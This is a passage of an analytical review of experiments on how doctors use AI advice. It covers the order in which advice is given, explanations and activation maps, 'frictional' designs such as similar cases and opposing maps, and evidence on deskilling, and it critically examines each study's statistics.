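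The second half of Kasparov's idea also held in the simulation. Small teams of weaker radiologists beat teams of stronger ones with the same model if the weaker teams used a better rule. This is evidence about how to combine opinions, but it can't show how a doctor reacts to advice.

### Advice before or after the first judgement

The group tested that in the knee MRI and ECG experiments reported in *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023). *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with those from X-rays and endoscopy.

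In the MRI experiment, 14 radiologists read 240 scans, half under each protocol. In the ECG experiment, the researchers randomly divided 44 medical professionals in Siena between the protocols and gave them 20 tracings. Both experiments used a simulated AI, which was 80% accurate on the scans and 70% accurate on the ECGs.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. Under the "displacement" protocol, the doctor never sees the AI's advice. If the AI disagrees with the doctor, a second doctor reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decides.

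| Experiment | Doctors alone | AI alone | Human-first | AI-first | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| ECGs | 54% | 70% | 66% | 82% | 63% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | not tested | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 77% | 82% | 80% | not tested | 85% |

In both experiments that tested the order of advice, doctors did better when they saw the AI's answer first, by 7 points for the scans and 16 for the ECGs. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice improved on their first answers, but in three of the four experiments they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

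The AI-first participants can't simply have copied the advice. The AI was right on 70% of the ECG cases, while the readers were right on 82%. Even if they accepted every correct answer from the AI, they must have overruled it on at least 12 of the 30 cases per hundred where it was wrong, or 40%. The same calculation for the radiologists gives at least 20%.

Nobody recorded unaided answers under the AI-first protocol, so there is no way to check whether those ECG readers were better to begin with or whether those scans were easier. Random assignment makes this unlikely to explain the 16-point difference between ECG readers, but the 7-point difference for the scans is less certain. Both experiments measured accuracy on the day, and neither tested whether human-first work keeps doctors' skills intact. If it does, a hospital might accept a few more errors now.

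Displacement was the most accurate protocol in three experiments, though its lead over human-first for the X-rays was not significant. It is the majority rule from the Kasparov study, and the researchers again simulated it by combining answers they already had. It needs a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happened for 32% of the knee scans, while human-first needs two judgements on every case. Displacement did badly on the ECGs because readers who are right only 54% of the time alone are poor at settling disagreements with the AI.

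The estimate looks more precise than it is. The researchers calculated its margin of error from the number of simulated runs, so they could make the margin as narrow as they liked by adding runs. More runs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 14 radiologists.

Cabitza and colleagues also offer formulas for choosing a protocol in advance. For AI-first, the predicted accuracy is the AI's own accuracy or the level of appropriate reliance, whichever is higher. In the ECG experiment they put appropriate reliance at 0.84, which predicts 84% accuracy, close to the 82% they observed. But Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 for what appear to be the same readers, which would lower the prediction to 70%, the accuracy of the AI alone. A hospital shouldn't choose a protocol this way until the measure is more stable.

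### Individuals and groups

Natali, Marconi and colleagues asked whether the order of advice matters when people decide together in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026). They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with four possible answers each. The AI was a mock chatbot with prepared replies, 13 of them correct (68.4%). The first nine replies were all correct, to build trust.

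Everyone first spent a minute on the puzzle alone. Twenty-two students then consulted the AI individually, while the others worked in groups of four. Some groups saw the AI's advice before they discussed the puzzle, and others agreed on an answer first. "AI-first" therefore has a narrower meaning here, because the students in AI-first groups had already committed to their own answers.

The individuals got 69.1% of their final answers right, almost the same as the AI. Groups that saw the advice before deliberating reached 79%, and groups that deliberated first reached 75%. None of these results was significantly better than the AI's. Groups showed less automation bias than individuals. Groups that deliberated first showed less automation bias than those that saw the advice first, but more conservatism bias. This looks like the same trade-off as in the medical experiments, where people who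 commit to an answer before seeing the advice use it less.

Discussion time may explain part of the difference. Groups that saw the advice first had two minutes to discuss it, and the others had one.

It is also unclear how many groups took part. The paper reports six, which fits 46 students. But the average group had 2.71 women and 1.28 men, which fits seven groups and not six, and the statistical tests imply that three groups saw the advice first and four deliberated first. Either way, the comparison involves only a few groups, and the 19 answers from one group are not independent of each other.

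Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improved performance most, but their figures don't obviously support this. Among groups that deliberated first, discussion reduced errors by 16%, and consulting the AI then reduced the remaining errors by 41%. They also found that the AI helped weaker performers most. Some of their larger improvement would be expected even without any aid, because people who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to do better on the next.

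### How the results compare with other research

Researchers at MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence reviewed more than 100 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, according to MIT Sloan. The MUDI lab's human-first results mostly fit this pattern. Its AI-first results are exceptions, and the ECG result is a large one, so it would be worth having another team replicate it with a real AI.

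Other researchers are studying questions that the reliance patterns leave open, such as whether doctors defer to a machine in particular or to any second opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms, on which a first reader had marked suspicious areas. For half the cases, they didn't know whether that reader was a colleague or an AI. Comparing the two halves can separate the effect of the marks from the effect of knowing who made them.

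These patterns don't show how much thought went into a decision. A doctor who studies wrong advice and rejects it produces the same pattern, 101, as one who never looks at it. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a questionnaire to tell such people apart, although it would depend on how well respondents can judge their own effort.

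In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) use eight dimensions to describe how people and machines work together. Order is only one of them. The others are who takes part, who has authority, how much of the task the AI covers, how easily the people and the AI can each get more information, how much information they share, whether people can shape the AI's input, and what kinds of output the AI can give. Almost all the clinical studies they reviewed paired one person with one AI, so there is little evidence on how the order of advice affects a whole medical team.

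## Do explanations and deliberate friction improve decisions?

Developers add explanations to decision-support systems hoping to help people catch the AI's errors. Suppose a program reports a fractured vertebra and shows an activation map, an image marking the areas that most influenced its output. The doctor has reason to doubt the advice if the map highlights a rib, and to accept it if the map highlights a crack in the vertebra. Such explanations help only if wrong advice usually comes with a worse explanation and doctors can see the difference.

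### Persuasive explanations for wrong advice

The white-box paradox occurs when a persuasive explanation makes people accept wrong advice. In *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues looked for signs of it in the Siena electrocardiogram experiment that also tested the order of advice.

A cardiologist wrote a short explanation for each of the simulated AI's 20 diagnoses and made eight of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis and gave their own, then read the explanation and could change their answer. They also rated how clear, appropriate and useful each explanation was.

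The doctors rated the wrong explanations about as highly as the correct ones (p = .79), which suggests that explanations may not expose errors. Higher ratings also went with more changes of diagnosis. The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, but the second was not statistically significant (p = .077). The study therefore suggests how the paradox could arise but doesn't establish that it did. The correlations also don't show which came first, since doctors may rate an explanation highly because it changed their minds.

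Some evidence comes from outside the group. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which seems to describe the same study, adds that physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. In a mammography experiment covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists made biased decisions in about one in five manipulated cases, even when they had heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on.

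### Poor explanations for correct advice

The opposite mistake is to reject correct advice because its explanation is irrelevant. The group calls this the XAI halo effect, after the tendency to let one trait of a person or thing influence how people judge its other traits.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students what appear to be the same 19 logic puzzles and mock chatbot as in the group's study of individual and team decisions. Seven of the chatbot's 13 correct answers came with a good explanation, and six came with one that matched the answer but was irrelevant to the solution. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly removed the word "flowers" from a list but explained that the remaining words were colours, when the real reason was that they were all names of flowers.

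The advice was equally correct in both sets of puzzles, but the students did significantly worse when the explanation was irrelevant (p < .001). A random student's score on the well-explained puzzles would be higher than another student's score on the badly explained ones about 79% of the time. The effect was largest for the students with the lowest scores (p = .04).

Confidence did not differ significantly (p = .086), and Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students didn't notice the poor explanations. That inference is weak, because with only 22 students a real drop in confidence could easily fail to reach significance. It is also hard to see why students who noticed nothing wrong would reject the advice more often.

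Their suspicion may have been reasonable. The chatbot's answer was always right when its explanation was good, but right in only six of 12 cases when its explanation was misleading. A bad explanation was therefore a useful warning sign, although people who treated it as one lost points on the six puzzles that the researchers analysed.

The two sets also contained different puzzles, so something other than the explanations could have caused the gap. The researchers say the badly explained puzzles were easier, which would make the effect more striking. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same puzzles and vary only the explanations.

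The 22 students are probably the same ones who consulted the AI individually in the study of individual and team decisions, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Outside researchers studied a related harm in *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people. Incorrect explanations reduced people's performance during the collaboration with the AI and left them with flawed strategies for doing the task afterwards. For a trainee, learning a flawed strategy could be worse than getting one wrong answer.

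### Advice with activation maps

*Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) reported a much more encouraging result. Sixteen orthopaedic clinicians looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays without help. Three weeks later they read the same images with the AI's verdict and an activation map. Their average accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, and the increase remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .035). The AI alone was 77% accurate. The clinicians showed no sign of automation bias and seldom dismissed correct advice.

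The improvement was statistically significant for the more experienced half of the group but not for the less experienced half, although that half's improvement was also fairly large relative to the spread in scores. Eight people in each half is too few to show that experience made the difference.

The study also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because the verdict and the map arrived together and the whole increase might have come from the verdict. No comparison group read the X-rays twice without help, so some of the increase might have come from seeing the images before, though three weeks is long enough to forget many of them.

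Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, asked which kind of map works best. They gave eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists 18 spine X-rays with the AI's advice. Surgeons had labelled the images using CT and MRI scans, which gave more reliable labels than a vote on the X-rays alone.

Developers usually take activation maps from the last layer of a neural network. In this study, doctors were about 4 percentage points more accurate with maps from the layer before, which showed finer details. In one rare fracture, for example, the finer map marked a telling bend at the front of the vertebra, while the usual map mostly highlighted a part of the bone that this type of fracture doesn't affect.

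Colour seemed to matter too. Some doctors saw maps in the standard red and blue, and others saw maps that were red for "fracture" and blue for "no fracture". Accuracy was about 5 points lower with the second scheme, even though it sounds more intuitive. But the first group also received the AI's verdict in words, while the second had to read it from the colour, so the text may explain the gap.

The published margins of error look too narrow. Famiglini and colleagues resampled their 16 accuracy scores into samples of 100, which can't add information about other doctors. In the comparison of layers, the observed difference of 4.1 points falls outside its own 95% interval of 4.5 to 5.9. The study supports testing maps before using them but is weak evidence for choosing a particular one.

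### What frictional AI means

If explanations can't be relied on to make people think, a designer can change what the system requires them to do. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach frictional AI, an umbrella term for systems that encourage reflection over mindless reliance, although this slows decisions somewhat. Such a system can make the doctor answer first, delay its advice, offer several possible answers or abstain. It can also present arguments for opposing diagnoses or show similar past cases.

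A human-first protocol is therefore already a form of friction. The group's newer designs change the content of the support as well as its timing.

### Similar cases without a verdict

In *Never tell me the odds*, the doctor makes a first diagnosis, and the system then shows three similar X-rays with known diagnoses instead of giving a verdict. Two share the doctor's diagnosis and one has the opposite, so a doctor who answers "fracture" sees two fractured spines and one intact one. The group calls these examples pro-hoc explanations, from the Latin for "instead of that", because they replace the AI's advice.

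Ten specialists and six residents each read 18 X-rays, for a total of 288 decisions. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The doctors changed 16 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse, which left six fewer errors, or one fewer for every 48 decisions.

The paper describes the technology impact as significantly positive, but the published counts don't support this. They give a value of 1.14, with a standard 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.71 that includes 1, the value for no effect.

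A more eye-catching claim is that specialists avoided one error in every six aided diagnoses. That would be 30 errors in their 180 decisions, but all 16 doctors together made only 11 corrections. The figure comes from a formula for what the paper calls the "number of decisions needed":

number of decisions needed = 1 / [2Φ(*d*/√2) − 1]

Here *d* is the effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the spread in scores. Φ(*d*/√2) is the chance that a random score from the better of two bell curves beats a random score from the other. For the specialists, *d* was 0.30, which gives 6. The formula compares distributions of scores and doesn't count errors. For the whole group, an effect size of 0.05 would give about 35, but the reported figure is 50, close to the real count of 48.

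The specialists' error counts can be worked out from the published percentages once two apparent misprints are corrected. The specialists fixed ten errors and made two new ones, so on balance the support prevented one error per 22.5 decisions. That is still a respectable result if it holds up. The residents fixed one error and made three new ones, but rated the support as more useful than the specialists did.

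The choice of examples may be part of the problem. Two of the three examples always support the doctor's first answer, even if it is wrong, and 50 of the 61 initial errors remained uncorrected. The doctors' confidence also rose more often than it fell. Cabitza and colleagues see this as a possible sign of a good user experience, but greater confidence is desirable only when the diagnosis is right.

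### One success and one failure

In *Let Me Think!*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tried to make doctors question the AI. Sixteen orthopaedists read 18 spine X-rays with the AI's verdict and an activation map. They then saw two similar past cases in which the AI had given the same verdict, only one of which it had got right.

Accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly. The doctors changed only about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse, and experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes. They also found the reflective explanations more useful than less experienced doctors did.

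The design may not have been able to help much. Every X-ray came with one past case the AI had got right and one it had got wrong, so the display cast as much doubt on the AI when it was right as when it was wrong. To learn anything from the display, the doctor had to judge which past case the new one resembled more. The group argues that such support could still preserve critical judgement over time, but it didn't measure that benefit.

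### Opposing explanations

The third design works like a courtroom, with the doctor as judge. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues showed spine surgeons and radiologists two activation maps for each X-ray, one for "fracture" and one for "no fracture", without a recommendation. There were again 16 participants and 18 images, chosen for their difficulty. Participants first recorded a diagnosis without help.

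Experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases (p = .045) and, according to the paper, accuracy rose by 0.24 overall. Confidence also rose on complex cases. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing two opposing maps was too demanding.

This is the best result for any of the three frictional designs, but a p-value of .045 in one subgroup is weak evidence. If researchers tested four separate combinations of experience and difficulty, chance alone would produce at least one result below .05 about 19% of the time. The comparison is also with unaided diagnosis, so it can't show whether two opposing maps work better than an ordinary verdict.

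Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, have since looked for better ways to make such maps. Maps from a generative method overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments. This overlap is encouraging about their quality, but it doesn't measure the decisions doctors would make with them.

In a separate comparison, 11 radiologists in the Swiss canton of Ticino preferred a prototype that offered several diagnoses with evidence over one that gave a single answer. Only the difference in how well the prototypes fitted their working conditions was statistically significant after correction. The researchers measured the radiologists' acceptance of the prototypes but did not measure accuracy.

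The five spine X-ray experiments may overlap, so it would be unwise to treat them as five independent results. The pro-hoc experiment reused the X-rays selected for the reflective one. *Color Shadows 2* and *Evidence-based XAI* tested the same kinds of map, and all five experiments had 16 clinicians and 18 images. Some of the doctors may therefore have taken part more than once, although the descriptions of their specialties differ.

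### How much deskilling has anyone measured?

The main argument for friction is that easy advice may erode doctors' skills. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on this risk and on upskilling inhibition, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. Upskilling inhibition mainly threatens trainees, since a resident who always sees the AI's answer may never learn to work through a difficult case alone.

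Their systematic search found 22 publications. Six were interview studies of people's attitudes and beliefs. The other 16 were reviews, conceptual articles, an essay and opinion pieces, including the 2017 JAMA viewpoint by Cabitza and his co-authors. None of the 22 is described as directly measuring doctors' skills before and after they used AI. A broader narrative review covered 62 articles, including some of the 22.

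From the 22 publications, Natali and colleagues drew 17 concerns, which they sorted by the clinical skills that a British examination for physicians tests. They found physical examination, differential diagnosis (working out which of several conditions explains the symptoms), clinical judgement and communication with patients particularly vulnerable. The list is a useful record of what people fear, but it can't show how often any of it happens. Authors also disagree about the mechanism, with some regarding over-reliance as a cause of deskilling and others as a consequence. Natali and colleagues describe most accounts as speculative or fragmented.

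The group's fieldwork has the same limitation. In an 18-month study of radiologists at work, junior doctors worried that early exposure to AI would cut their learning short, and senior doctors described times when reassuring AI output had made them less concerned. These observations are valuable, but the researchers didn't test whether the junior doctors had learned less.

In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is closer to a measurement of deskilling than anything in the MUDI lab's own experiments, because it records how doctors performed without AI after it had been introduced. The study was observational, so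 changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

### The cost of friction

Friction takes time and may lead doctors to disregard good advice, and the group's own results give some support to this objection. In its two experiments on the order of advice, doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer from the start. In two spine studies, *Color Shadows 2* and the pro-hoc experiment, doctors began at about 79% accuracy. They reached 89% in the first, with a verdict and a map, but only 81% in the second, with similar cases and no verdict. The studies differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much the missing verdict reduced accuracy.

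It is less clear how much extra time pro-hoc support takes. In the experiment, residents took about four minutes longer than specialists, but no one worked with ordinary advice, so there are no times to compare these with.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) accept that a single authoritative recommendation may improve performance in the short term. The group argues that friction helps in the longer term by keeping doctors skilled and alert enough to notice when the AI is wrong. This argument assumes that using AI erodes doctors' skills, which Cabitza and colleagues admit still needs strong empirical confirmation. They argue that a cautious approach should treat it as true until someone shows otherwise.

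That is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but a weaker one for accepting avoidable errors in the meantime. If a frictional design leads a doctor to miss a fracture today, the patient is harmed for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. The Polish study makes the fear of deskilling more credible, but it didn't test friction as a remedy. The group's experiments didn't either, because they measured diagnoses made with the support available, not how well the doctors worked without it months later.
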